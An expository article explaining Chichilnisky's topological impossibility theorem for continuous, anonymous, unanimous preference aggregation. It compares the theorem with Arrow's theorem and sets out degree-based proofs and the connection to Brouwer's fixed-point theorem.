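# Chichilnisky's topological counterpart to Arrow's theorem, and when continuous, anonymous preference aggregation is possible

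## Arrow's theorem and the topology needed to follow the argument

Chichilnisky's theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into a single preference. It shows that when preferences can vary by small degrees, as preferences over public budgets can, no method of combining them meets all of three conditions. The first is continuity, which means that small changes in people's preferences make only small changes to the result. The second is anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who holds which preference. The third is unanimity, which means that if everyone has the same preference, that preference is the result. Graciela Chichilnisky (1980), in *Social choice and the topology of spaces of preferences*, traced the difficulty in part to the shape of the space that preferences form. She and the economist Geoffrey Heal then showed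 that, with some technical provisos, the spaces that allow such a method are those without holes.

Economists usually compare Chichilnisky's theorem with an older and better-known one. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Kenneth Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individual rankings into a reasonable collective ranking, and found that none satisfies a short list of modest conditions.

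### Arrow's four conditions

In Arrow's setting, a fixed group of agents each rank a fixed set of options from best to worst, possibly with ties. A ranking must compare every pair of options and be transitive, so an agent who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. A profile lists one preference for each agent. An aggregation rule is a function that turns every profile into one social preference, which for Arrow must also be a ranking. The rule must cover all profiles because the group picks it before anyone knows which profile will occur. Three options allow 13 rankings, including ties, so three agents can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

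In the form that Lauwers (1999), in *Topological social choice*, gives them, the conditions are these:

- Universal domain: the rule yields a social ranking for every possible profile.
- The Pareto condition: if every agent strictly prefers a to b, so does society.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, or independence for short: the social ranking of a and b depends only on how the agents rank a and b, and not on where they put c.
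- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose strict preferences always become society's, whatever the others want.

Arrow's theorem says that with three or more options and a finite number of agents (at least two), no aggregation rule meets all four.

Arrow's theorem requires at least three options and finitely many agents. With two options, majority voting meets every condition. With infinitely many agents, the Pareto condition and independence no longer force an individual dictator (Bonifacio 2026, *Dictatorial profiles*). *Social choice with infinite populations* (Chichilnisky and Heal 1997) illustrates this with continuous preferences. Suppose the agents form an infinite sequence and their preferences converge to a limit. A rule can then take the limit as the social preference, and no single agent can alter it. With a finite list of agents, the same rule selects the last agent's preference,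 which makes that agent a dictator.

### The voting cycle

The standard illustration of the problem goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. Arrow's version has a community choosing among disarmament, cold war and hot war. Call the options a, b and c, and let three agents rank them abc, bca and cab, best first. Majority voting takes the pairs one at a time:

| Pair | Agent 1 (abc) | Agent 2 (bca) | Agent 3 (cab) | Majority |
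|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | a | b | a | a, by 2 to 1 |
| b against c | b | b | c | b, by 2 to 1 |
| c against a | a | c | c | c, by 2 to 1 |

Society prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the collective ranking is cyclic and has no best option. The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If society first votes on a against b and then on the winner against c, it chooses c, but if it starts with b against c, it chooses a.

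Majority voting meets the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship. *Condorcet's Paradox as Non-Orientability* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) describes it as lacking universal domain, because it returns no ranking at this profile.

The Borda count avoids the circle by counting points, but it violates independence. With three options, a first place earns two points and a second place one. In the profile above every option gets three points, so the result is a three-way tie. Now suppose the agents change their rankings to bac, cab and bca. Agent 1 still prefers a to c, and the other two still prefer c to a. Yet a now has two points, b four and c three, so society has gone from indifference between a and c to preferring c.

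Arrow's theorem generalizes Condorcet's example by showing that every non-dictatorial rule that meets the Pareto condition and independence produces a contradiction at some profile. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, proves the theorem in this form, and for three agents without ties the proof is short enough to follow by hand. Independence means that the rule settles each pair using only the votes on that pair. The Pareto condition means that the rule follows a unanimous vote. D'Antoni shows that the rule must also treat all pairs alike, and that reversing every vote must reverse the result. Rules can then differ only in whether each agent wins or loses when that agent disagrees with the other two, which leaves eight possible rules.

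Three of the eight rules are dictatorships, where only one particular agent wins alone. Under majority voting nobody wins alone, and Condorcet's profile produces a cycle. The same profile produces a cycle in the opposite direction under the rule where everybody wins alone. Under the remaining three rules, exactly two agents win alone. Suppose they are agents 2 and 3, and agents 1, 2 and 3 rank the options cba, bca and cab respectively. Only agent 3 prefers a to b, and only agent 2 prefers b to c, so each wins. All three prefer c to a. The social preference is again a cycle, and the other two rules of this type fail in the same way. D'Antoni's general proof gives a contradictory profile for any larger finite number of agents. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends the result to rankings with ties.

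### Options that vary continuously

Many collective decisions set a quantity, such as a budget share or a tax rate, that can take any value in a range, whereas an election offers only a handful of candidates. Arrow's definition of a "social state" includes the amount of each commodity each person has, the labour each person supplies, the resources used in each kind of production, and the amount of public activities such as municipal services and the erection of statues.

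Arrow's theorem does not exclude such options, since it sets a minimum of three and no maximum. His conditions, however, make no use of the fact that some options are nearly the same. Universal domain admits an agent who ranks a tax rate of 20 per cent first and 20.1 per cent last. An economist who leaves out preferences like that as implausible has given up universal domain, and the theorem as stated above no longer applies. (There are versions with weaker domain conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though they still demand a good deal of variety among the profiles.)

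Lauwers argues that when options are continuous, it also becomes reasonable to require that nearby profiles give nearby results. This condition has no effect when the options are candidates, because two candidates, or two rankings of them, are either the same or clearly different. Two bundles of goods, however, can be too close for anyone to tell apart, and it is natural to suppose that if a is better than b, then anything close enough to a is also better than b. Once preferences are smooth in this way, two preferences can also be too close to tell apart. If a rule gives very different results for them, small errors in reporting or measuring what people want could greatly change the outcome. Lauwers nonetheless calls the continuity condition controversial, partly because whether a rule is continuous depends on what one chooses to treat as close.

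### Closeness, deformation and holes

Topology studies closeness and the features of a shape that survive bending and stretching but not tearing. A topology on a set specifies which members are close to each other. For points in ordinary space, distance determines this. A map (a function from one such set to another) is continuous if we can keep the change in its output as small as we like by making the change in its input small enough.

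Measuring angles on a circle gives an example of a discontinuous map. The map assigns each point its angle, measured anticlockwise from the easternmost point, from 0 up to but not including 360 degrees. It is continuous everywhere except at the easternmost point, where points close together on either side have angles near 0 and near 360 degrees.

In this report, a circle is only the curve, without the disc it encloses, and a sphere is only the surface of a ball. These shapes are useful here because each point on a circle corresponds to a direction in the plane, and each point on a sphere to a direction in space. *Solving the social choice problem under equality constraints* (2017) mentions that Chichilnisky used the circle to represent linear preferences over bundles of two collective goods. A linear preference has the same direction of improvement everywhere, for instance "three units of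 parks for every unit of roads".

A homotopy is a continuous deformation of one map into another. Suppose f and g are continuous maps from a space X to a space Y. A homotopy between them is a continuous map H that takes a point x of X and a number t between 0 and 1, gives a point of Y, and satisfies

H(x, 0) = f(x) and H(x, 1) = g(x).

If t is time, H gradually changes the map f into the map g. Every map along the way must take its values in Y, and those values must vary continuously as the time and the point change.

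A space is contractible if it can shrink continuously, within itself, to a single point. This means there is a homotopy from the map that leaves every point where it is to the map that sends every point to one chosen point x₀. The requirement that the shrinking stay within the space matters most in the examples that follow.

A disc is contractible. Let each point travel in a straight line to x₀ at a steady speed:

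H(x, t) = (1 − t)x + t x₀.

At t = 0 no point has moved, at t = 1 every point has arrived, and all points stay in the disc throughout. The formula works for any convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

The same formula fails on a circle, because a straight line between two points of the circle passes through the inside, which is not part of the space. Sliding each point along the circle to x₀ by the shorter way round also fails, because points on either side of the one directly opposite x₀ move in opposite directions, which tears the circle there. No other continuous deformation works either. As a point goes once round the circle, its image makes a whole number of net turns. That number is one before the deformation starts and zero at the end, when the image stays at x₀. A continuous deformation cannot make a whole number jump from one to zero.

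Take a single point away from the circle and the obstacle is gone. Put the gap at angle 0, so that every remaining point has an angle θ strictly between 0 and 360 degrees, and let

H(θ, t) = (1 − t)θ + 180t.

Removing even one point from a circle leaves a bent piece of line. Every remaining point can slide along it to the point opposite the gap without crossing the gap.

Like a circle, a sphere cannot shrink to a point within itself. The sphere's hole is the hollow it encloses, which is harder to picture because a rubber band lying on the surface can always slide together to a point, unlike a band running once round a circle. A hole in this sense can be a gap that a loop goes round, a hollow that a surface encloses, or something similar in higher dimensions.

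Averaging gives a first hint of why this matters for combining preferences. The average of two points in a disc is also in the disc, but the average of two opposite points on a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle.

### How the two theorems compare

In *Social Aggregation Rules and Continuity*, Chichilnisky (1982) shows that for smooth preferences no continuous rule can be both anonymous and unanimous, even when every agent's preference is linear. As in Arrow's theorem, there are finitely many agents and the rule must handle every profile. But the preferences form a continuous space instead of a finite list of rankings, and the rule must meet different conditions.

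Chichilnisky's theorem uses continuity in place of Arrow's independence condition. Both conditions link the result at one profile to the result at another. Independence requires society's ranking of a and b to stay the same when agents change their minds only about other options, however drastically. Under continuity, a slight shift in agents' preferences can change the social preference as a whole only slightly. Lauwers reports Chichilnisky's finding that neither condition implies the other.

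The remaining two conditions do correspond to Arrow's, but one is stronger and the other weaker. Anonymity is stronger than non-dictatorship. For example, a committee of seven whose chair has two votes has no dictator, but its voting rule is not anonymous. Unanimity is weaker than the Pareto condition because it applies only when the agents agree about everything, whereas the Pareto condition applies whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another.

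Chichilnisky changed both the setting and the axioms, so her theorem is a counterpart to Arrow's rather than a generalisation of its statement. Neither theorem follows from the other simply by reading its statement more broadly. However, *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) recounts that Yuliy Baryshnikov found a single topological proof for both in 1993.

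## Chichilnisky's model: smooth preferences as points in a space, and three axioms

We need to treat each preference as a point before we can ask how close two preferences are or what shape a set of preferences has. Chichilnisky's method, which builds on a 1972 paper by the economist Gerard Debreu, describes a preference by the direction in which the agent would most like to move from each option.

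### From a utility function to a direction at each option

The options form a region A of Euclidean space, with one dimension for each quantity the group has to settle. Suppose a town must decide how much to provide of two public goods, parks and roads. An option is then a pair (x, y) of x units of parks and y units of roads, and A could be the square in which both amounts range from 1 to 4. There can be any number of goods, but A has to be a solid piece. In *Topological Complexity of Manifolds of Preferences*, Chichilnisky (1986) takes A to be a closed cube, a closed ball, or any region that can be smoothly deformed into one of these.

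A utility function u represents an agent's preference if it gives higher numbers to the options that the agent likes better. Its gradient at an option lists its rates of change, one for each good:

Du(x, y) = (∂u/∂x, ∂u/∂y).

We can picture the gradient as an arrow pointing in the direction in which utility rises fastest. The arrow is at right angles to the indifference curve through the option (the curve of options the agent likes equally well), and its length measures how fast utility rises in that direction.

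An agent with utility u = xy wants both goods and cares more about whichever is scarcer. The gradient of u is (y, x), so at x = 3 units of parks and y = 4 units of roads, it is (4, 3).

The length of this arrow depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. The functions 10xy and ln(xy) rank all options exactly as xy does, so they represent the same preference, but their gradients at the same option are (40, 30) and (1/3, 1/4). All three arrows point the same way. In general, if f is a smooth function with positive slope, then replacing u with f(u) multiplies each gradient by a positive number and leaves its direction alone. Chichilnisky therefore divides each gradient by its length, written ‖Du(a)‖:

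p(a) = Du(a) / ‖Du(a)‖.

All three functions now give the arrow (0.8, 0.6) at the option (3, 4). The preference p is the collection of these unit-length arrows, one at each option in A.

Scaling the arrows removes all information about intensity. An agent who cares strongly about parks and roads and one who barely cares have the same p if they rank the options the same way, so a rule that uses only p cannot give the first agent more weight for caring more. Arrow's rules also use only rankings. Chichilnisky counted this restriction as one source of the paradoxes of social choice.

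The indifference curves alone don't determine a preference, because u and −u have the same curves but rank the options in opposite orders. The arrows show which side of each curve is better.

### Linear preferences

Now take an agent with u = 3x + 4y. The gradient is (3, 4) at every option, and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so

p = (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8)

everywhere. This agent is always indifferent to exchanging four units of parks for three units of roads, however much of each the town already has. A preference of this kind is linear, and a single arrow describes it completely.

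If we draw the arrow from the origin, its tip lies on the circle of radius one, about 53 degrees anticlockwise from (1, 0). Every other point on the circle also represents a linear preference. An agent at (1, 0) cares only about having more parks, and one at (0.6, −0.8) wants more parks and fewer roads. An agent at (−0.6, −0.8) reverses every comparison that our first agent makes. The model allows all of these preferences because it doesn't require agents to want more of a good.

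With three goods, the linear preferences form an ordinary sphere, and with more goods, a higher-dimensional one. With one good there are only two preferences, "more" and "less", and the group can decide by majority vote, with ties going to "more". This rule is anonymous and unanimous, and it is trivially continuous because the two preferences are not close to each other. Chichilnisky's impossibility therefore needs at least two goods, much as Arrow's needs at least three options.

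Linear preferences are a very small part of the space of all smooth preferences, as Huang (2008) points out in *Is a continuous rational social aggregation impossible on continuum spaces?* But they are enough to prove that no rule exists. Suppose a rule for all smooth preferences met the three axioms. We could apply it only to linear preferences and take the arrow of the social preference at one fixed option. This would give one direction for each profile, and so a rule for linear preferences that also meets the three axioms. If no such rule exists for linear preferences, then none exists for all smooth preferences. However, as Huang stresses, finding a rule for linear preferences would not show that one exists for preferences in general.

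### The distance between two preferences

To compare two preferences p and q, Chichilnisky measures the gap between their arrows at every option and takes the largest gap:

d(p, q) = sup ‖p(a) − q(a)‖, over all options a in A.

(The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no gap exceeds.)

For linear preferences the gap is the same everywhere, so d is the straight-line distance between two points on the circle. The preferences (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) are about 0.28 apart. Opposite preferences are 2 apart, the greatest possible distance.

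When a preference is not linear, the gap depends on the option. On the square where both goods range from 1 to 4, the arrows for u = xy and the linear preference u = x + y both point at 45 degrees wherever the town has equal amounts of the two goods, so there is no gap there. The gap is widest at the corners (1, 4) and (4, 1), and its size there, about 0.53, is the distance between the two preferences. Two preferences are close only if their arrows nearly agree at every option.

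Other definitions of distance would also work. Lauwers reports Chichilnisky and Heal's observation that their results only require a distance under which closeness between linear preferences is ordinary closeness between points on the sphere.

### The three axioms

Let P be the preference space and n the number of agents, at least two. A profile (p₁, …, pₙ) is a point of Pⁿ, the space made of n copies of P. Two profiles are close if each agent's preference in one is close to the same agent's preference in the other. An aggregation rule is a function

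F: Pⁿ → P,

and Chichilnisky asks that it meet three conditions:

- Continuity: for every profile (p₁, …, pₙ) and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if d(pᵢ, qᵢ) < δ for every agent i, then d(F(p₁, …, pₙ), F(q₁, …, qₙ)) < ε.
- Anonymity: F(p₁, …, pₙ) = F(pπ(1), …, pπ(n)) for every permutation π of the agents.
- Unanimity: F(p, …, p) = p for every p in P.

A function that meets all three is a Chichilnisky rule, a name that *Topological Aggregation of Preferences* (1994) uses.

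The notation F: Pⁿ → P also requires the social preference to belong to P. Le Breton, Trannoy and Uriarte (1985) point out in *Topological Aggregation of Inequality Preorders* that any restriction on agents' preferences therefore also applies to the social preference. If P contains only linear preferences, for example, the rule cannot resolve a disagreement by choosing a nonlinear one.

Chichilnisky (1991), in *Markets, Arbitrage and Social Choices*, defends continuity on statistical grounds. A planner usually has to estimate a population's preferences from a sample. A fine enough sample approximates the true distribution, and a continuous rule then gives a good approximation of the social preference. This is a reason to want some form of continuity, but it doesn't settle which measure of closeness is right.

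### Comparing the axioms with Arrow's

Anonymity rules out a dictator. Suppose agent 1 is a dictator, and let p and q be two different linear preferences. If agent 1 has p and agent 2 has q, society must have p. If they swap, society must have q. But anonymity requires the same result both times, which is a contradiction.

We can compare unanimity with the Pareto condition using two agents who have linear preferences over two goods. Baigent explains in *Harmless Homotopic Dictators* that, on the circle, the Pareto condition requires the social preference to lie on the shorter arc between the agents' preferences, unless they are exactly opposed. If one agent's preference is at 37 degrees and the other's is at 53, the social preference must be between 37 and 53 degrees, inclusive. Any direction outside that arc would reverse some comparison on which both agents agree.

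When the two agents have the same preference, the arc shrinks to a single point and society must choose it, so the Pareto condition implies unanimity. The converse is false because unanimity doesn't restrict society's choice when the agents' preferences differ. If the agents are at 37 and 53 degrees, unanimity would even allow society to choose 225 degrees, the opposite of the midpoint between them. When the agents are exactly opposed, the Pareto condition doesn't restrict society's choice either, because they never both strictly prefer the same option in a pair.

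A rule that averages angles shows that continuity does not imply Arrow's independence condition. Suppose every agent wants more of both goods or is indifferent to one of them, so all angles are between 0 and 90 degrees. Society's angle is their average. On this quarter of the circle, the rule meets all three of Chichilnisky's axioms.

Society may have to choose between one more unit of parks and one more unit of roads. An agent prefers the parks if the agent's angle is below 45 degrees and the roads if it is above.

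| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average | Agent 1 prefers | Agent 2 prefers | Society prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50° | 25° | parks | roads | parks |
| 40° | 90° | 65° | parks | roads | roads |

The agents' preferences between the two options are the same in both rows, but society's preference changes. Independence forbids this.

With an odd number of agents, the median angle avoids the problem. The median is below 45 degrees exactly when most agents' angles are, so the rule decides this pair, and likewise every other pair, by majority vote. Lauwers notes, citing a 1976 result by Nitzan, that the median on the quarter circle satisfies independence and the Pareto condition as well as continuity and anonymity. So the conditions on the two lists can all hold at once if the agents' preferences are similar enough.

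Independence is much more demanding in other settings. Lauwers also cites work by Campbell (1992) on options that vary continuously. If individual and social preferences are continuous, independence leads to rules such as dictatorship, or inverse dictatorship, in which the social preference is always the reverse of one agent's.

### Rules that meet two of the three axioms

On the full circle, it is easy to meet any two of Chichilnisky's axioms.

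A constant rule returns the same preference, say (0.6, 0.8), whatever the agents want. The result never changes, even when agents swap preferences, so the rule is continuous and anonymous. It violates unanimity because it returns that preference even when all the agents share a different one.

Averaging angles, which works on the quarter circle, fails on the full circle. Measure each agent's angle θ from the easternmost point as before, and let

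F(θ₁, …, θₙ) = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n.

This rule is anonymous, and it is unanimous because the average of n equal angles is that angle. But suppose that one agent is at 1 degree and another at 3, so the average is 2. If the first agent turns two degrees clockwise, to 359, the average jumps to 181. Both agents still mainly want more parks, but the social preference is now for fewer. The rule therefore violates the Pareto condition as well as continuity. Measuring angles from a different starting point would only move the jump.

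The median has the same defect. If three agents are at 1, 2 and 120 degrees, the median is 2. If the first agent moves two degrees, from 1 to 359, the median becomes 120.

Adding the agents' arrows and scaling the sum back to length one avoids angles and treats all points of the circle alike. But it gives no answer when two agents are exactly opposed, because their arrows cancel, and no choice of answer for that case makes the rule continuous. If one agent stays at 0 degrees while the other moves from 179 to 181, the sum points to 89.5 degrees at the start and 270.5 at the end, with a jump as the second agent passes 180.

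Dictatorship satisfies continuity and unanimity but not anonymity. If F(p₁, …, pₙ) = p₁, the social preference changes exactly as agent 1's preference does, and when all agents have the same preference, the social preference is that one too.

A rule can also violate anonymity without having a dictator. Lauwers gives an example for two agents on the circle. Add the arrows with weights that depend on how far apart they are,

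‖p₁ − p₂‖ p₁ + (2 − ‖p₁ − p₂‖) p₂,

and scale the result to length one. When the agents nearly agree, almost all the weight is on agent 2. As they move apart the weight shifts to agent 1, and when they are exactly opposed, agent 1 has all of it. The arrows therefore never cancel, and the rule is continuous. It also meets the Pareto condition, and neither agent always wins. But the agents are not interchangeable. If agent 1 is at 0 degrees and agent 2 at 90, society is at 22.5 degrees, and if they swap preferences it is at 67.5.

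### What the model assumes

All agents draw their preferences from the same space P. Without this assumption, anonymity would be hard even to state, because swapping two agents' preferences could give one of them a preference outside that agent's admissible set. This might happen on a committee of employers and union members if the two sides have different admissible sets.

Anonymity also assumes that the group has no reason to treat its members differently. It excludes weighted voting by shareholders and any rule that gives more say to experts or to the people a decision affects most. These rules may be reasonable, but the theorem does not cover them.

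The preferences must be smooth, since otherwise there may be no gradient at some options. Le Breton and colleagues, who study preferences over income distributions, drop this requirement because the Gini index, the best-known measure of inequality, is not differentiable. The index adds up the absolute differences between people's incomes, and an absolute difference has a kink where the two incomes are equal.

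The basic model also assumes that no agent is satiated inside A. Suppose someone's ideal is 2 units of parks and 3 of roads, and any departure from it is worse. The arrows point towards (2, 3) from every side, and the gradient there is zero, so it can't be scaled to length one. Ideal points like this are common in budget decisions, so this is a substantial assumption. Chichilnisky's second impossibility theorem covers cases where the gradient of the social preference vanishes inside the region, and she maintains that the impossibility holds whether or not preferences allow satiation. Huang objects that her framework does not define satiation points and regions of indifference consistently.

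The model excludes agents who are totally indifferent, because their preferences have a gradient of zero at every option. Chichilnisky also rules out total indifference for society, on the grounds that it leaves the problem of allocating resources unsolved, though some critics would allow it.

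## Why no rule satisfies all three axioms on the full space

For two agents on the circle, adding the arrows gives the direction midway between them along the shorter arc. This midpoint rule fails only where the agents are exactly opposed. If agent 1 is at 0 degrees, the outcome jumps from about 90 to about 270 degrees as agent 2 passes 180.

### Why the midpoint rule has no repair

No choice of outcome for exactly opposed agents removes the jump, so a repair would also have to change the rule for nearly opposed agents. Suppose agent 1 stays at 0 degrees and, as agent 2 moves from 170 to 190, society's preference turns steadily from 85 to 275 through 180. This removes the jump, but society now agrees with agent 2 when the two are exactly opposed. Now suppose both agents turn together from that position, staying opposed, until agent 1 is at 180 degrees and agent 2 is at 0. If society still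 agrees with agent 2, its preference is now at 0 degrees. But the agents have only swapped preferences, so anonymity requires society's preference to be at 180, as before.

To rule out every repair in which society's preference drifts away from agent 2's as the pair turns, let both agents' preferences make one full turn anticlockwise with a fixed gap of s degrees between them. Both finish where they started, so society's preference does too, after a whole number of net turns.

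- If s = 0, the agents always agree. By unanimity society turns with them, so it makes one turn.
- If s = 180, the agents have swapped preferences after half a turn. By anonymity society is back where it began, after some whole number k of turns. The second half of the journey repeats the same pairs of preferences with the agents exchanged, so society makes another k turns, or 2k in all.

If the rule is continuous, society's path changes gradually as the gap widens from 0 to 180 degrees. The number of turns is always a whole number, so it can't change gradually and must stay the same. Therefore 2k = 1, which is impossible.

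This proves the theorem for two agents and two goods. For larger groups and more goods, we need a more general way of counting turns.

### Degree

The degree of a continuous map f from the circle to itself is the net number of anticlockwise turns that f(θ) makes while θ makes one.

- The map f(θ) = θ has degree 1.
- The map f(θ) = 2θ has degree 2. By the time θ reaches 180 degrees, f(θ) has already been round once.
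- A constant map has degree 0. So does f(θ) = 60 sin θ, which swings out to 60 degrees, back through 0 to −60, and home again. Any map that misses even one point of the circle has degree 0, because a full net turn would pass through every point.
- The map f(θ) = −θ has degree −1, because it goes round once in the opposite direction.

The degree of a map from a sphere to itself counts how many times the map wraps the sphere around itself. For example, doubling every longitude on a globe while leaving latitudes alone gives a map of degree 2. The degree is always a whole number, and continuously deforming the map cannot change it. Lauwers notes that the converse also holds, so any two such maps with the same degree can be deformed into each other.

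### Adding up the agents' degrees

Suppose F is a continuous rule for n agents whose preferences are points on the circle. If agent i's preference goes once round the circle while everyone else's stays fixed, society's preference makes some whole number of turns, which we call agent i's degree, dᵢ. This number doesn't depend on the other agents' preferences, because changing them gradually deforms the map continuously, and a continuous deformation can't change the number of turns.

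We can also let all the agents go round together, sharing the same preference p throughout. Let D be the degree of the map that sends p to F(p, …, p). Then

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

In *Social choice and game theory*, Chichilnisky (1983) gives a short geometrical proof for two agents. The proof represents each profile (θ₁, θ₂) as a point in a square whose sides run from 0 to 360 degrees. If the agents make a full turn together, the profile follows the diagonal from (0, 0) to (360, 360). If instead agent 1 makes a full turn while agent 2 stays at 0, and then agent 2 makes a full turn while agent 1 stays still, the profile follows two edges of the square, and society makes d₁ turns followed by d₂.

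The diagonal deforms gradually into the route along the edges by sweeping across the triangle between them. Every intermediate route runs from (0, 0) to (360, 360), which are the same profile, with both agents at 0 degrees, so society makes a whole number of turns on each route. A whole number can't change gradually, so it stays the same throughout the deformation, and D = d₁ + d₂. The same argument works for n agents, with an edge route on which they turn one at a time.

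For linear preferences over three or more goods, Lauwers uses algebra instead of the picture. A list of n whole numbers records how many times a sphere of profiles wraps around each agent's copy of the preference sphere. The list is (1, 1, …, 1) if all agents move together, and it has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere if only agent i moves. The lists for the individual agents add up to (1, 1, …, 1). A continuous rule preserves such sums, so its degree when all agents move together is the sum of its degrees when each agent moves alone.

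Some rules for two agents on the circle show how the formula works:

| Rule | d₁ | d₂ | D | Axiom it violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same preference | 0 | 0 | 0 | unanimity |
| Agent 1 is a dictator | 1 | 0 | 1 | anonymity |
| Lauwers's rule with weights that depend on the gap between the agents | 1 | 0 | 1 | anonymity |
| θ₁ + θ₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | unanimity |
| 2θ₁ − θ₂ | 2 | −1 | 1 | anonymity |

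The rule θ₁ + θ₂ is continuous and treats the agents alike, but it violates unanimity because it puts society at 100 degrees when both agents are at 50. Halving the sum would restore unanimity, but a direction on the circle has two halves. The angles 100 and 460 degrees are the same direction, but their halves, 50 and 230 degrees, are different directions. Averaging angles requires a choice between the two halves, and no way of choosing is continuous around the whole circle.

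### The impossibility theorem

Chichilnisky proved that no rule for aggregating linear preferences is continuous, anonymous and unanimous when there are two or more goods and a finite number n ≥ 2 of agents.

To prove it, suppose that F is such a rule. Fix some preference e. By anonymity,

F(p, e, …, e) = F(e, p, e, …, e) = … = F(e, …, e, p),

so society responds in the same way whichever agent moves alone, and all agents have the same degree d. By unanimity F(p, …, p) = p, which has degree 1. Since F is continuous, the sum formula applies and gives

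1 = nd.

But d is a whole number, and no whole number multiplied by 2 or more gives 1. The rule F therefore cannot exist.

Relaxing unanimity slightly doesn't help. In *Topological aggregation, the twin paradox and the no show paradox*, Chèze (2016) uses the fact that a continuous map from a sphere to itself has degree 1 if it never sends a point to its exact opposite. This is because sliding each image back to its original point along the shorter arc deforms the map into the identity. When all agents move together under a continuous, anonymous rule, the degree is nd, which is never 1. So there is some preference p for which the rule returns the exact opposite when every agent has p. The rule that always returns 53 degrees does this when everyone is at 233. The rule θ₁ + θ₂ does it when both agents are at 180, since their sum is 360 degrees, the same direction as 0.

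Chichilnisky's *Intersecting families of sets and the topology of cones in economics* replaces unanimity with a weaker condition, which on a sphere requires only that the degree be 1 or −1 when all agents move together. Since nd can't equal −1 either, the impossibility remains.

Chèze also derives paradoxes that need neither anonymity nor unanimity. Suppose one agent gives up their own preference and adopts another agent's. We might expect society to move closer to the preference the two now share, unless it is already there. Chèze proves that no continuous rule for three or more agents on a sphere always behaves this way. Under such a rule, if two agents moved together while the others stayed put, society could never have the exact opposite of their shared preference. Their combined degree would therefore be 1, so

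d₁ + d₂ = d₁ + d₃ = d₂ + d₃ = 1,

and each of the three agents would have a degree of one half. A similar argument shows that no family of continuous rules, one for each number of agents, always brings society closer to the preference of an agent who decides to take part.

### From linear preferences to all smooth preferences

The impossibility carries over to all smooth preferences, because a Chichilnisky rule G for them would give one for linear preferences. We obtain it by reading the social preference's arrow at one fixed option a:

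F(p₁, …, pₙ) = G(p₁, …, pₙ)(a), for linear p₁, …, pₙ.

This arrow has length one, so F takes values on the sphere. F is anonymous because G is. If all agents have the same linear preference p, then G returns p, whose arrow at a is p itself, so F is unanimous. F is continuous because the gap between two preferences' arrows at a can't exceed the distance between the preferences. F would therefore be a Chichilnisky rule on the sphere, which is impossible.

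The argument does not depend on any property of the nonlinear preferences, so it also works for any smaller space that contains all the linear ones. Allowing society to choose from a richer set of smooth preferences therefore does not remove the impossibility.

Chichilnisky's second impossibility theorem allows the gradient of the social preference to vanish, so the arrow at the point a might have length zero. Its proof therefore needs an extra step, which Lauwers supplies. When all agents share a linear preference, the social arrow at a has length one. Every other profile of linear preferences can be reached from there by gradual changes, and a continuous rule can't jump from length one to length zero. So the arrow at a never vanishes at these profiles, and the earlier argument applies. This step assumes that a zero arrow is not close to any direction, and some critics choose a different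 topology.

### Earlier proofs by mathematicians

Mathematicians had proved the statement about spheres decades earlier. Trigos-Arrieta and Turzański (2003), in *On Aumann's Theorem that the sphere does not admit a mean*, credit it to a 1943 article by Georg Aumann. A mean is a continuous function of several points that ignores their order and returns p when all the points are p. These conditions are the same as Chichilnisky's three axioms. Chèze reports that Beno Eckmann proved the result independently in 1954. Lauwers finds no sign of a social choice interpretation in Eckmann's article. Chichilnisky connected the result to collective decisions by observing that spaces of preferences contain such spheres.

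Trigos-Arrieta and Turzański also prove the case of two points on the circle without using degree. They lay a grid over the square of profiles and colour each grid point according to which half of the circle the supposed mean falls in. They then follow the boundary between the colours. As the grid becomes finer, these boundaries approach a connected set on which the mean takes exactly two values. This is impossible for a continuous function, which maps connected sets to connected sets.

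### Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and the Möbius strip

Every continuous map f from a disc, including its edge, to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point x where f(x) = x. This is Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which economists often use to prove that an equilibrium exists. In *On fixed point theorems and social choice paradoxes* (1979), Chichilnisky showed that a Chichilnisky rule for two agents and two goods exists if and only if some continuous map from the disc to itself has no fixed point. Brouwer's theorem therefore implies that no such rule exists, and the impossibility of such a rule implies Brouwer's theorem for the disc.

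In the square of profiles, an anonymous rule's values on one side of the diagonal determine its values on the other, so we need only consider the triangle between the diagonal and two edges. This triangle is topologically a disc. The axioms are easy to satisfy on its border. Society's preference can match the agents' shared preference along the diagonal and stay at 0 degrees along the two edges, where one agent is at 0.

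The rule can't be extended continuously to the inside of the triangle. As the profile goes once round the border, society's preference makes one turn. The border can shrink through the inside of the triangle to a single point, where there are no turns, but if the rule were continuous, the number of turns couldn't change as the border shrank. A different choice along the edges doesn't help, because anonymity requires the same number d of turns along each edge. Society's preference then makes 1 − 2d turns round the whole border, an odd number and so never zero.

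A continuous map f from the disc to itself with no fixed point would give a Chichilnisky rule. For each point x of the disc, draw a ray from f(x) through x, and send x to the point where the ray meets the edge. This map is continuous and leaves points already on the edge in place. Shrinking the triangle's two edges to a single point turns the triangle into a disc with the unanimous profiles round its edge, and sending each profile to the edge in this way is then a Chichilnisky rule. In the other direction, Chichilnisky uses the fact that a map from the border to the circle extends over the whole disc only if its degree is zero, which is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem.

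Chichilnisky also indicated how to extend the result to more goods and any finite number of agents. Tanaka's *On the equivalence of the Arrow impossibility theorem and the Brouwer fixed point theorem* applies her idea to Arrow's theorem with two individuals and three alternatives.

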